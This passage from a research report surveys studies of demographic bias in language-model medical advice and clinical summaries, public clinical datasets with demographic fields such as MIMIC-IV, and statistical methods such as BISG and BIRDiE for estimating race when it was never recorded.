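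Plans for women were 10% less likely to cover safety and risk control, which implies that roughly 85% of women's plans covered it, compared with 94% of men's. When experienced nurses rated 500 of the plans, the men's scored 0.34 points higher for safety on a five-point scale. The men's higher scores may reflect a stereotype about men, if GPT-4 treated an angry man as a greater danger to staff. Other gaps did not follow social disadvantage either. Plans for low-income patients scored 0.33 points higher for completeness than plans for middle-income patients.

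A topic missing from a care plan is like an omission from a summary, except that there is no source text to show that the topic belonged there. The 100 repetitions make the results precise for this scenario but not for other patients.

### Choosing treatments and tests

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested the medical advice of nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. Each case had one version without a demographic label and 23 versions with one, covering race, income, housing, gender identity and sexual orientation. The models chose from fixed answers about urgency, further tests, treatment and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 7 April 2025, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. *AI health literacy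 as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that this version used 1,000 cases, with 32 versions of each, and produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the question. In the 2024 version, labels such as "Black", "unhoused" and "transgender woman" raised the average urgency score by less than 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale. But GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for an unhoused patient than for the same patient without a label. In the final version, some LGBTQIA+ labels raised such recommendations about six- to sevenfold.

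A few of these differences might be reasonable. A doctor may keep a homeless patient in hospital because the patient has nowhere to recover. The models' tendency to recommend more advanced scans for high-income patients is harder to justify.

The contrast between questions reappeared in May 2026, when *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* put the same questions to OpenEvidence, a tool that draws on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US doctors use daily. In 100 cases with 20 labels, its advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent across labels, but its advice on mental health screening varied sharply.

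Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found no detectable disadvantage for women or minorities. In November 2026 they tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, some at more than one setting. The models rated patients' pain and made decisions about opioids in six new cases and 50 existing ones. They varied the patient's sex and race, using four races, and compared each answer with the answer for a white man. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant.

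On the 50 existing cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10, too small to matter clinically. The opioid results were less precise. For the least certain comparison, the data ruled out only gaps larger than about 16 percentage points in how often a model offered the drug. The models differed far more from one another, recommending the high dose to white men in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model. Several, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small versions and not their developers' strongest models.

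A pilot for this study is more relevant to summaries than the study's main results. When the case included the patient's own pain rating, two of the four models repeated that number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of responses. Young and Matthews removed the ratings because a copied number is not evidence of a model's judgement. Much of writing a summary, however, is copying from the record. If the record includes "pain 9/10", a model has less scope to underrate a Black patient's pain, but it can still leave the rating out.

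Advice often comes with an explanation, which resembles a summary more than a multiple-choice answer does. *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026) measured answers and explanations separately. Six models answered 150 medical exam questions, first without a demographic prefix and then with six prefixes that combined race and sex. The answer changed in 20.3% of the 5,400 comparisons. A model judge, GPT-4o mini, flagged stereotypes in the explanation in 3,128 comparisons (58%).

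Models that changed their answers more often did not necessarily have more explanations flagged. OpenBioLLM changed its answers most often but had the second-lowest rate of flags. MedGemma changed the fewest answers, yet the judge flagged an average of 3.68 of its six explanations per question. An auditor who checked only the answers could therefore miss biased wording in the explanations.

Both overall rates are doubtful as measures of bias. Each model had the same number of comparisons, so the overall answer-change rate should equal the average of the six models' rates, but that average is 36% and the published overall rate is 20.3%. No clinician checked the judge's flags, and the researchers did not compare the changed answers with run-to-run variation. Some prefixes also contradicted the question. One introduced a 45-year-old white man before a question about a 25-year-old woman.

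### Why the results conflict

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, found 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias, some of which reported clear differences and others few or none. The studies usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing them with each other cannot explain why their results vary. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

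In the study by Omar and colleagues, the same models, cases and labels produced tiny gaps in urgency and very large ones in mental health referrals, so the choice of outcome measure matters a great deal. The results also show that labels for housing or sexual orientation can have stronger effects than labels for race. The pain study covered only race and sex and included no questions about mental health, so it would have missed the largest of these effects.

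How a test conveys race can also affect its results. In the pain study, six differences were significant when Young and Matthews corrected for multiple comparisons only within each model. All six favoured Black patients and occurred when the case stated the patient's race outright. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that developers train models to respond carefully to explicit mentions of race.

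Names avoid that problem but bring their own associations. One version of Google's Gemma rated pain an average of 0.13 points lower for a white man called Greg Baker than for other patients, but only 0.01 points lower for a white man called Todd Walsh. A test with Greg Baker as the only white man would have suggested that the model rates white men's pain lower than everyone else's. Cues other than names and labels can also have an effect. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) found discriminatory behaviour when researchers varied 32 indirect characteristics of emergency patients.

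Real notes contain many such cues. *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 on predictions from hospital notes and recorded conversations, such as whether a patient would die within a year. The models predicted worse outcomes for Black patients even when the prompt did not state race, although differences in illness may explain part of this. Adding race and gender to the prompt had mixed effects on the gaps.

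Results for one model may not apply to another, or even to the same model on another task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Baichuan was more likely than Qwen or Ernie to underrepresent ethnic minorities when inventing patients. Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often, but also suggested that women needed less pain medication. Technical settings can also change a model's advice. In the pain study, a compressed copy of Gemma on a local computer recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points less often than a fuller copy on a commercial service, though the gaps between patient groups did not change significantly.

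### Why biased advice and biased omissions need not occur together

A model can include the same facts for everyone and still weigh them differently when it gives advice. Suppose a bisexual man comes to hospital with a broken wrist. A model might recommend a mental health assessment because of his sexual orientation. Its summary of the visit could still be complete, because the record contains no psychiatric history to leave out.

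Conversely, a test of a model's advice can miss bias in its summaries. The invented patient stopped taking apixaban after her stools turned black. Given her full record, a model may advise the doctor to look for bleeding whether she speaks Cantonese or English, but mention the black stools only in the summary for the English-speaking version.

Multiple-choice questions are especially poor at detecting omissions. If a record contains 20 important facts and only three determine the right answer, a model could ignore the other 17 for one group without changing its answer.

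Yang and colleagues came closest to measuring both problems in the same patients. They found 16 reports with biased patient information and 11 in which GPT-3.5 recommended clearly better treatment for white patients. But they counted the two problems separately, so the figures do not show whether any reports had both.

A hospital could test whether summaries introduce differences in advice between groups by asking a model for advice twice on each version of a record, once from the full text and once from the summary alone. If the advice differed between groups only when it came from the summaries, the summaries would have lost or distorted something that affects care.

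## Which datasets of clinical text carry demographic fields

To compare summaries for Cantonese and English speakers, an auditor needs records that include each patient's language. Few public datasets have this field, and the best-known of these all come from one hospital in Boston.

### How often studies report who the patients were

Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies of clinical summarisation published between 2019 and mid-2024. Only four reported patient demographics. Three of them gave sex, race and ethnicity, and the fourth gave only age and sex. None of the 30 assessed bias.

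Fifteen studies used MIMIC, a family of public datasets from the Boston hospital, whose tables record sex, age, race or ethnicity, and language. Only four studies in total reported demographics, so at least 11 of the 15 left out information that their researchers could have looked up.

*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) examined 201 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions. Of these, 43 (21.4%) gave some demographic information. Age appeared in 35 papers, sex or gender in 32, race, ethnicity or cultural background in 11, and education in nine. These figures are a poor guide to clinical records, because 133 of the 201 papers used social media posts, which rarely come with demographic details, and only 10 used health records.

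### Fields and mentions

A dataset can include a patient's age in its text without having a field for it. MTS-Dialog is a public collection of short doctor–patient dialogues, each paired with a section of a clinical note. The copy that galgantar published as *MTS-Dialog-cleaned* has columns for the dialogue, the section heading and the section text, but none for age, sex or ethnicity. Yet one of the notes describes a 55-year-old patient.

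An auditor could search the text for mentions of demographic details, but would find them only for patients whose clinicians wrote them down. If doctors note "speaks Cantonese" only when the language barrier has caused trouble, the auditor would identify only the Cantonese speakers with the most difficult consultations and count the rest as English speakers. The gap in summary quality between the two groups could then look larger than it is.

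If a demographic field is missing, the auditor should find out why. Sometimes nobody collected the information, and sometimes the hospital removed it before publication or published it in a separate file. MIMIC-IV, the current version of the Boston data, is an example of the last two. Race is in a separate table from the notes, so a researcher who downloads only the notes will not see it. The language field showed a question mark for patients who did not speak English until July 2024, when version 3.0 replaced the question marks with the names of the languages (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Anyone using an older copy can get the missing languages by downloading a newer one.

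### The main public datasets

The table covers datasets that researchers use for summarisation or could adapt to it. Its details come mainly from the datasets' own documentation, including *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), *Discharge Me* (Xu, 2024) and *Aci-bench* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023). *Aci-bench* also describes MTS-Dialog.

| Dataset | Size | Text | Demographic fields | Suitable tests |
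|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-Note | 331,794 discharge summaries of 145,915 patients | Real, Boston | Sex, age, race, language, insurance and marital status, in linked tables | Observational and counterfactual |
| Discharge Me | 109,168 emergency admissions | Real, a subset of MIMIC-IV-Note | Sex and race; the others by linking to MIMIC-IV | Observational and counterfactual |
| MedDec | 451 discharge summaries | Real, Boston | Ethnicity, language, insurance, religion and marital status, in linked MIMIC-III tables | Counterfactual; observational only for large gaps |
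| ACI-Bench | 207 consultations | Role-played or scripted | Gender, plus invented names | Counterfactual |
| MTS-Dialog | 1,701 short dialogues | Dialogues written to match sections of notes | None | Counterfactual, where the text mentions the detail |

MedDec contains the discharge summaries in which Amiri and colleagues counted medical decisions. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American industry group, includes only MedDec and Discharge Me in *Datasets*, its list for people who test discharge summaries. The patients in both datasets come from the same hospital.

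Much less public data exists for notes written from consultations. Yim and colleagues compared eight collections, only three of them public: ACI-Bench, MTS-Dialog and PriMock57, a set of 57 role-played consultations. Together these three hold 1,965 items, most of them snippets. The other five belong to companies and hold about 820,000 items, nearly all in one collection of real consultations owned by Nuance, which makes the DAX Copilot scribe. The companies may know the patients' age, sex and language, but outsiders can't use that information to check for gaps between groups.

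ACI-Bench has a gender field, but its patients are fictional. The consultations were originally created for marketing demonstrations. In 112 of them, a doctor and a volunteer acted out a visit from a list of symptoms, and medical experts wrote the other 95. If summaries were worse for the female patients, the cause might be the illnesses they were given. Comparing summaries of the same consultation with only the patient's gender changed avoids this problem. Some reference notes also state a name or age that nobody mentions in the conversation. A model that sees only the transcript can't supply that detail, so the tester shouldn't count it as an omission.

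### Joining notes to demographic fields

MIMIC's documentation explains that two numbers link each note to the other tables, one for the patient and one for the admission. An auditor can use them to build a test set in five steps:

1. Choose the discharge summaries and note both numbers for each.
2. Look up race, language and insurance by the admission number, and sex and age by the patient number.
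3. Work out the patient's age at the time of the admission. MIMIC-IV shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount and gives the patient's age in one of the shifted years. A woman who was 70 in "2150" was therefore about 74 when she came to hospital in "2154".
4. Cut out the section that the model has to write, and keep it as the reference summary.
5. For an observational comparison, store the demographic fields in a separate file. For a counterfactual test, write them into the text and then change them.

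For the fourth step, Discharge Me provides separate copies of two sections of the discharge summary, the account of the hospital stay and the instructions to the patient. Both sections also remain in the full summary, so the auditor still has to remove them before giving the text to the model.

Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, built a test set from the discharge summaries of 1,001 intensive-care patients, chosen at random from MIMIC-IV's test set. They kept only what the staff knew on admission and took age, gender and ethnicity from the structured tables. For each patient they made one version with the other gender, four with other ethnicities and 20 with other ages. They also changed vital signs such as heart rate, which brought the total to 166,731 altered notes.

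Eight language models then predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and how long the patient would stay in intensive care. Changing gender or ethnicity usually had a small effect on the predicted stay, but for some models and groups it changed the predicted category for up to 23% of patients. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for white and Asian patients. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues did not test summaries, but anyone with access to MIMIC could have a model summarise the same pairs of notes, then count the omissions in each summary.

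A swap test gives every patient every label, so all 1,001 notes can contribute to each comparison. An observational comparison would have to use the patients' real ethnicities, and because only about 35 patients were Hispanic, it would have 80% power only for gaps of about 24 percentage points or more. The researchers report no missing demographic values, but 13.2% of patients were categorized as "Other/Unknown", and someone comparing real patients would have to decide how to handle them.

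The full MIMIC-IV dataset has much larger groups. Brown University's *Dataset Demographics* counts 223,452 patients with at least one hospital stay, including 28,972 Black, 13,234 Hispanic or Portuguese and 10,496 Asian or Pacific Islander patients. About 6% of patients have no recorded race because it was unknown or unobtainable, or because they declined to give it.

Some language groups are still small. If omission rates are near 50% and the comparison group is very large, the smallest gap that an audit of n patients can detect with 80% power is about

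1.4 / √n

The table applies this formula on the generous assumption that every patient has a discharge summary.

| Patient's language | Patients | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6,783 | 1.7 points |
| Chinese | 3,369 | 2.4 points |
| Haitian Creole | 1,003 | 4.4 points |
| Vietnamese | 494 | 6.3 points |
| American Sign Language | 152 | 11.4 points |
| Somali | 36 | 23.3 points |

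The count does not separate Cantonese from Mandarin, so a problem that affected only Cantonese speakers might not show up in the average for "Chinese". MIMIC's admissions table also has no column for interpreters, so it does not show whether a patient whose language is Spanish had a professional interpreter, a daughter who interpreted, or no interpreter.

Existing results on these data may not be usable for comparing groups. According to Stanford AIMI's *Discharge Me!* (2024), the competition's organisers scored each team on a hidden sample of 250 admissions and averaged the scores. If the sample resembled the hospital's overall patient population, it included about 12 Asian patients. The full final test set has 10,962 admissions, of which roughly 500 would be for Asian patients, so an auditor would do better to rerun the models on the full set.

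Joining tables can also change who is in the sample. When the notes were released in January 2023, MIMIC-IV covered 431,231 admissions, but at most 77% of them had discharge summaries. The auditor should check whether the admissions without summaries came disproportionately from one group. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues give a similar warning about MIMIC's chest X-rays, which cover only emergency patients from 2011 to 2016.

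A patient's recorded race and language can differ between admissions because staff enter them anew each time. MIMIC's *The edstays table* describes a separate table for the emergency department, which holds self-reported race in 33 categories and "administrative gender", meaning the gender on file in the hospital system. An auditor needs a rule for conflicting entries, such as using the one from the admission that the model is summarising, and should set it before seeing any scores.

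MIMIC's access rules limit which software an auditor can test. Xu warns that sending the data to an outside company's model over the internet breaks the data use agreement. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini in a private environment to comply. A hospital that wants to test a commercial summariser on MIMIC would need a similar arrangement with the supplier.

### What de-identification removes

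Before a hospital can publish patient records, it has to remove details that could identify someone. American hospitals often follow the Safe Harbor rule in HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which lists 18 types of information to remove, including names, addresses and most dates. For MIMIC-IV-Note, the developers searched the notes with both hand-written rules and a neural network, and replaced everything that either one found with three underscores. In the structured tables, they recorded the age of everyone over 89 as 91.

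Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues write that MIMIC-IV's notes have had demographic details redacted, but their own example shows that this is only partly true. The phrase that introduces the patient no longer gives the age but still includes the word "female". A tester who adds "Gender: male" at the top of such a note has to change that word too, or the model will receive a contradictory record. The researchers used a text-comparison program to confirm that each edit had changed only the intended detail. Such a program can detect unwanted changes, but it can't detect a "she" that should have become "he". They also checked the notes by hand, as anyone repeating the method would have to.

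Because the names have been removed, a tester who wants to swap a typically Black name for a typically white one must first invent a name for every blank. Blanks can also lead a model to make up the missing details, as GPT-4 did in the study by Williams and colleagues. If notes about patients with interpreters name more relatives and staff, redaction will leave more blanks in those notes, and the model may fabricate more for those patients for that reason alone. Filling the blanks with consistent invented details before the test would reduce this problem, and the patient's real age is usually available from the tables.

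Redaction also rules out most demographic proxies, because they rely on surnames and addresses. A hospital must apply these proxies before removing those details.

### Names that the software misses

De-identification software makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools on 100 discharge summaries from the same Boston hospital group. The researchers filled every place where a name occurred with names from 16 sets, which differed by gender, race, popularity and the decade in which the names were common. Each set had 20 first names and 20 surnames. Ten copies of each summary per set gave 16,000 notes with 116,160 name mentions.

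Overall, the open-source program flair found 97.4% of the mentions, Amazon's commercial service found 92.5%, and the open-source spaCy found only 62.9%. Most of the tools had statistically significant gaps between groups on most of the four characteristics. On average, they recognised rare white names better than more common Asian ones.

That comparison probably understates the advantage of white names. Xiao and colleagues defined a rare name as one that appeared exactly five times for that sex in American records from the 2000s, which put Nicki and Marti among the men's names and Glenn and Lyle among the women's. The researchers found that most tools do worse when a name's usual gender differs from the gender in the surrounding text, so the rare white names were at an extra disadvantage. The size of any gap is less certain than one would expect from 116,160 mentions, because the same few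 names recur throughout.

The tools did worse on names that are also English words, whatever the patient's race. They also did worse on long notes and notes that named many people. Training two of the tools on clinical text with a wider range of names improved their overall accuracy and narrowed the gaps, especially those by race and name popularity.

The obvious harm is to privacy, since patients whose names stay in the text are easier to identify. Missed names can also distort an audit. Suppose a tool finds 94% of name mentions for one group and 92% for another, and each note has seven mentions. If the misses were independent, the share of notes with at least one name left in would be

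1 − 0.94⁷ = 35% and 1 − 0.92⁷ = 44%

Real names would then appear more often in one group's notes and blanks more often in the other's, which could affect the model's summaries. In practice, the same name tends to be missed repeatedly, so both shares would be lower.

This is unlikely to be a serious problem in MIMIC-IV-Note. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 99.9% for radiology reports and found no identifying details when they reviewed discharge summaries by hand. A hospital that prepares its own records with an off-the-shelf tool should measure the miss rate for each group. If it also plans a gender swap, it should remove the names first, because these tools handle notes that call "Mary" "he" badly.

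*Annotated MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for a study on deidentification of names* (2023) contains the names and marked-up notes that the researchers used. They would also suit a test of summaries, since the places for names are already marked and the other redacted details have realistic replacements. Suppose a test summarized each of 100 notes under two different names, and in 10% of the pairs only one summary omitted a given detail. The test would have 80% power to detect a gap of about 9 percentage points in omission rates.

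### Relying on one Boston hospital

MIMIC-IV covers people who came to the emergency department or intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It has no family doctors' records, and it can't be used to test an AI scribe because it has no transcripts of consultations. Its largest language groups after English include Russian and Cape Verdean Creole, which would be unusual in Leeds or Houston. The notes also seem to end in 2019, because the stays from 2020 to 2022 joined the database only after the notes came out. One advantage of their age is that no language model helped to write them.

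A larger sample from this Boston hospital would not show whether its results apply elsewhere. The confidence interval for a gap reflects the uncertainty from sampling patients within the hospital, but the gap may also vary between hospitals because clinicians write differently or have better access to interpreters. Suppose gaps vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Even if an auditor measured a 5-point gap in Boston perfectly, the average gap across all hospitals could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to +13 points. Estimating that standard deviation requires data from more than one hospital.

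The same limit applies to combining published studies. Chen and colleagues used records from this hospital, as did Amiri and colleagues, so agreement between their findings is weaker confirmation than agreement between findings from two hospitals would be.

### What synthetic records can replace

Synthetic records avoid the privacy problem because their patients don't exist. *MedSynth* (2025) provides more than 10,000 invented dialogues with matching notes, and a language model can write more. Synthetic records suit counterfactual tests, where the tester controls the patient's details and can plant a fact to see whether the summary keeps it. They can also include as many Somali speakers as the test needs. Rickman found that Gemma described women less directly in both the synthetic notes and the real care records, which gives some support for using synthetic records this way.

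The size of an effect may not carry over from invented records to real ones, however. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues also made a short version of each note that listed only the patient's demographics and vital signs. When they changed a vital sign, the models' predictions about death changed in 21.9% of the short notes but only 4.4% of the fuller ones. Demographic details might likewise have more influence in a short invented record than in a real one, where they are a few words among thousands.

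Simulated records also tend to be easier to summarise. Yim and colleagues compared 20 of ACI-Bench's simulated notes, which averaged 492 tokens, with 163 notes from real family medicine visits, which averaged 683. A model has less to leave out of a shorter visit, so one that omits little for any group in simulated records may still omit more for one group in real ones.

Synthetic records also cannot replace an observational comparison, because any difference between their groups comes from whoever wrote them. A language model that writes such records may add stereotypes. In the study by Docking and colleagues, o3-mini made far too many of its invented patients Black. A model may also leave out problems that real patients have. A synthetic record of the woman who stopped taking apixaban would include the word "non-compliant" only if its author had imagined her daughter translating part of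 the story and the doctor running late.

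## Estimating demographic fields that were never recorded

If the records don't include ethnicity or language, an auditor who wants to compare real patients can use a proxy, which is a guess based on other information, such as surname and address. A proxy that is right about most patients can still make a gap between groups look much smaller or larger than it is.

### Surnames and addresses

The best-known proxy is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which American health researchers developed to estimate a person's race. It combines two census tables. One gives the racial make-up of the people with a particular surname s, or P(r | s). The other gives the share of each racial group's national population that lives in a small area g, or P(g | r). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a person with that surname in that area belongs to race r:

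P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) ]

where Σ adds up the results for every racial group r′.

Suppose that 40% of people with a patient's surname are Black and 60% are white. The patient's district is home to 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The steps are

Black: 0.40 × 0.00006 = 0.000024

white: 0.60 × 0.00001 = 0.000006

P(Black | surname, district) = 24 / (24 + 6) = 80%

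The surname alone suggested that the patient was probably white, but the address reversed that.

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the counterexample of Asian Americans called Gupta, who are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The census surname list also covers only surnames shared by at least 100 people, which leaves out many minority surnames, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024).

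McCartan and colleagues tested BISG on a million voters in North Carolina, where the electoral roll includes self-reported race. The most probable race was correct for 76% of voters when the researchers used counties for location, and for 80% when they used census blocks. About 71% of the voters were white, so guessing "white" for everyone would have done nearly as well.

Published records no longer contain names and addresses, so a hospital has to run BISG before it removes them and keep the probabilities in a separate file. Data controllers may not allow this. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) could not compare demographic groups because the data controllers did not let the researchers link patient identifiers to the documents. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* had access to patients'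 names and used a program called ethnicolr to guess ethnicity from them. It kept only the 11,576 test reports for which the program could make a guess, so it may have excluded people with unusual names.

BISG also estimates only race, so it would probably identify the invented patient who stopped taking apixaban as Asian, but not as a Cantonese speaker who needs an interpreter.

### What wrong labels do to a gap

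Suppose that 80% of the patients labelled as group A belong to it, and so do 10% of the patients labelled otherwise. The model omits an important fact from 50% of summaries for group A and 40% for everyone else, a true gap of 10 points. If the label errors are unrelated to summary quality, the omission rates by label are

labelled A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 48%

labelled otherwise: 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 40% = 41%

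The measured gap is 7 points. In general,

measured gap = (a − b) × true gap

where a is the share of patients labelled A who belong to the group, and b is the share of the others who do. Errors by a model judge shrink the gap again. The more sensitive of the fact-checking judges that Fox and colleagues tested would turn these 7 points into about 2.

The formula fails when label errors are related to summary quality. Take 100 patients labelled A, of whom 80 belong to the group, and 200 labelled otherwise, of whom 20 do. This time the omission rate depends on whatever led to the label, such as living in a district with an overstretched clinic. It is 50% for everyone labelled A and 40% for everyone else. The true rates are then

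group A: (80 × 50% + 20 × 40%) / 100 = 48%

others: (20 × 50% + 180 × 40%) / 200 = 41%

Now the true gap is 7 points and the measured gap is 10. The labels are as accurate as before, but they exaggerate the gap instead of shrinking it. An auditor who divided by 0.7 to correct for label errors would report 14 points, twice the true gap.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (March 2026) found both effects in a study of car insurance, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to the average premium for their ZIP code, age and gender, and guessed each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. Among Black and white voters, 77% of those labelled Black and 11% of those labelled white were actually Black. The formula therefore predicts that the measured gap would be about 66% of the true gap.

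With self-reported race, premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for Black voters than for white voters. Misclassifying people's race, on its own, shrank the gap to $1.71, or 64% of its true size, much as the formula predicts. But when the researchers used the guessed race and the actual premiums, the gap rose to $3.42, because the software and the insurers both used ZIP codes. The software was more likely to label people as Black if they lived in mostly Black areas, where premiums tended to be higher.

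After adjusting for age, gender and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with guessed race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74). A hospital could have the same problem if its clinics in mostly Black districts were noisier or had shorter appointments, because estimating race from addresses would mix some of the clinic's effect into the measured effect of race.

### Labels or probabilities

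An auditor can use the probabilities from BISG in two ways. A thresholded estimate puts each patient in a group if the probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 80%, and drops anyone who falls short for every group. A weighted estimate doesn't assign anyone to a group. A patient with an 80% probability of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black patient and 0.2 of a white one:

rate for group r = Σ (pᵢ × yᵢ) / Σ pᵢ

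where pᵢ is patient i's probability of belonging to the group, and yᵢ is 1 if the summary has an omission and 0 if not.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) works out when each estimate is biased. It illustrates the bias using loans in two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, group B makes up the rest, and the auditor knows only where people live. The true and thresholded gaps in the table come from the paper's two examples, and the last column applies the weighted formula to the same numbers.

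| Loan approval rates | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area 100%, poor area 0%, for both groups | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Rich area: A 70%, B 80%. Poor area: A 20%, B 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

The thresholded estimate treats everyone in the rich area as group A, so it counts the whole difference between the neighbourhoods as a difference between the groups. The weighted estimate is correct in the first example because neighbours have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Weighting overstates group B's disadvantage in the second example, where members of B do better than their neighbours in group A, and would understate it if they did worse.

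That last case matters most for summaries. A model that treats similar patients differently because of their race creates a gap between neighbours, and a weighted estimate will tend to understate that gap.

Chen and colleagues also checked both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications with self-reported race, using only the census tract as a proxy. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. The thresholded result also depended on an arbitrary cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

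The truth doesn't always lie between the two estimates. In the second loan example both are too high, and in the North Carolina voter data both were too low.

### The range of gaps that fit the data

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show that no amount of data can usually determine the true gap from a proxy alone. The auditor knows how many patients in each district are Black and how many summaries have omissions, but not how the two overlap. If p is the share of a district's patients who are Black and y is the share of its summaries with an omission, the share of patients who are both Black and affected must lie between

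max(0, p + y − 1) and min(p, y)

Adding up the extremes over all districts gives the lowest and highest possible gaps.

Suppose two districts have 100 patients each, and 50 summaries in the first and 30 in the second have an omission. The table compares a weak proxy with a strong one. A positive gap means Black patients get worse summaries.

| Share of patients who are Black in the two districts | Thresholded gap | Weighted gap | Possible gaps |
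|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 20 points | 8 points | −40 to +80 points |
| 95% and 5% | 20 points | 18 points | +10 to +30 points |

With the weak proxy, the first district could have from 20 to 50 Black patients with an omission, and the second from 0 to 30. The data are therefore consistent with a large disadvantage for either group. The thresholded estimate is 20 points in both rows, so it doesn't show this uncertainty. With the strong proxy, the auditor can at least tell which group is worse off.

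When Kallus and colleagues used county and income as proxies for race, the range of possible gaps in mortgage approvals was wide and included zero. They also examined software that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for 4,891 patients. Here they had a much stronger proxy, genetic variants that differ in frequency between racial groups. The resulting range showed that the software was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who needed one. Even after adding the patients' other medicines to the proxy, they could not tell whether Black or white patients fared worse. Few audits of summaries will have genetic data, so their ranges are more likely to resemble those for mortgages.

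These ranges would remain even with infinitely many patients. In a finite sample, the auditor also has to add a confidence interval at each end.

### Correcting the estimate with surnames

A narrower answer requires an extra assumption. McCartan and colleagues propose one in a method called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). They assume that among people of the same race in the same place, surnames are unrelated to the outcome. For the patients with surname s in area g, the omission rate is then

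P(omission | s, g) = Σ [ P(omission | r, g) × P(r | s, g) ]

The auditor can measure the left side, and BISG supplies the last term. The unknowns are the omission rates for each race. Each surname provides another equation, and there are far more surnames than racial groups.

Suppose that in one district 80% of patients with one surname are Black, and their summaries have an omission rate of 48%. For another surname the figures are 10% and 41%. If B and W are the omission rates for Black and white patients,

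0.8 × B + 0.2 × W = 48%

0.1 × B + 0.9 × W = 41%

The solution is B = 50% and W = 40%, which recovers a 10-point gap from a 7-point difference. BIRDiE fits all the surnames together, and one version also uses data from other areas to make estimates for areas with few patients.

McCartan and colleagues tested it on the gap between Black and white North Carolina voters in registration as Democrats:

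| Method | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 |
| Weighted estimate | 24.1 |
| Thresholded estimate | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE, two versions | 47.9 and 48.5 |

BIRDiE removed about 80% of the weighted estimate's error, but nobody can check its main assumption without knowing people's race. That assumption is doubtful for summaries for two reasons. First, the model may respond to the patient's name if it appears in the source text. A hospital could remove names before the model summarises the records, but the test input would then differ from what the software receives in practice. Second, broad racial categories hide differences that surnames reveal. A patient called Wong is more likely than one called Gupta to need a Cantonese interpreter, so among Asian patients the surname may well predict the quality of the summary. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames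 by likely origin and checking whether the estimate changes.

Using addresses can also cause problems because it requires assumptions about location. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a version that uses only surnames, which avoids these assumptions but has more random error.

### Guessing race from the notes

When names and addresses have been removed, researchers can still try to estimate race from the notes themselves. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained software to distinguish Black from white patients using nursing notes from two hospitals, the one in Boston that supplies MIMIC and another in New York. They first deleted words such as "Black", "Caucasian" and "Creole". From the New York notes, they also deleted the names of neighbourhoods and hospitals that could reveal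 race.

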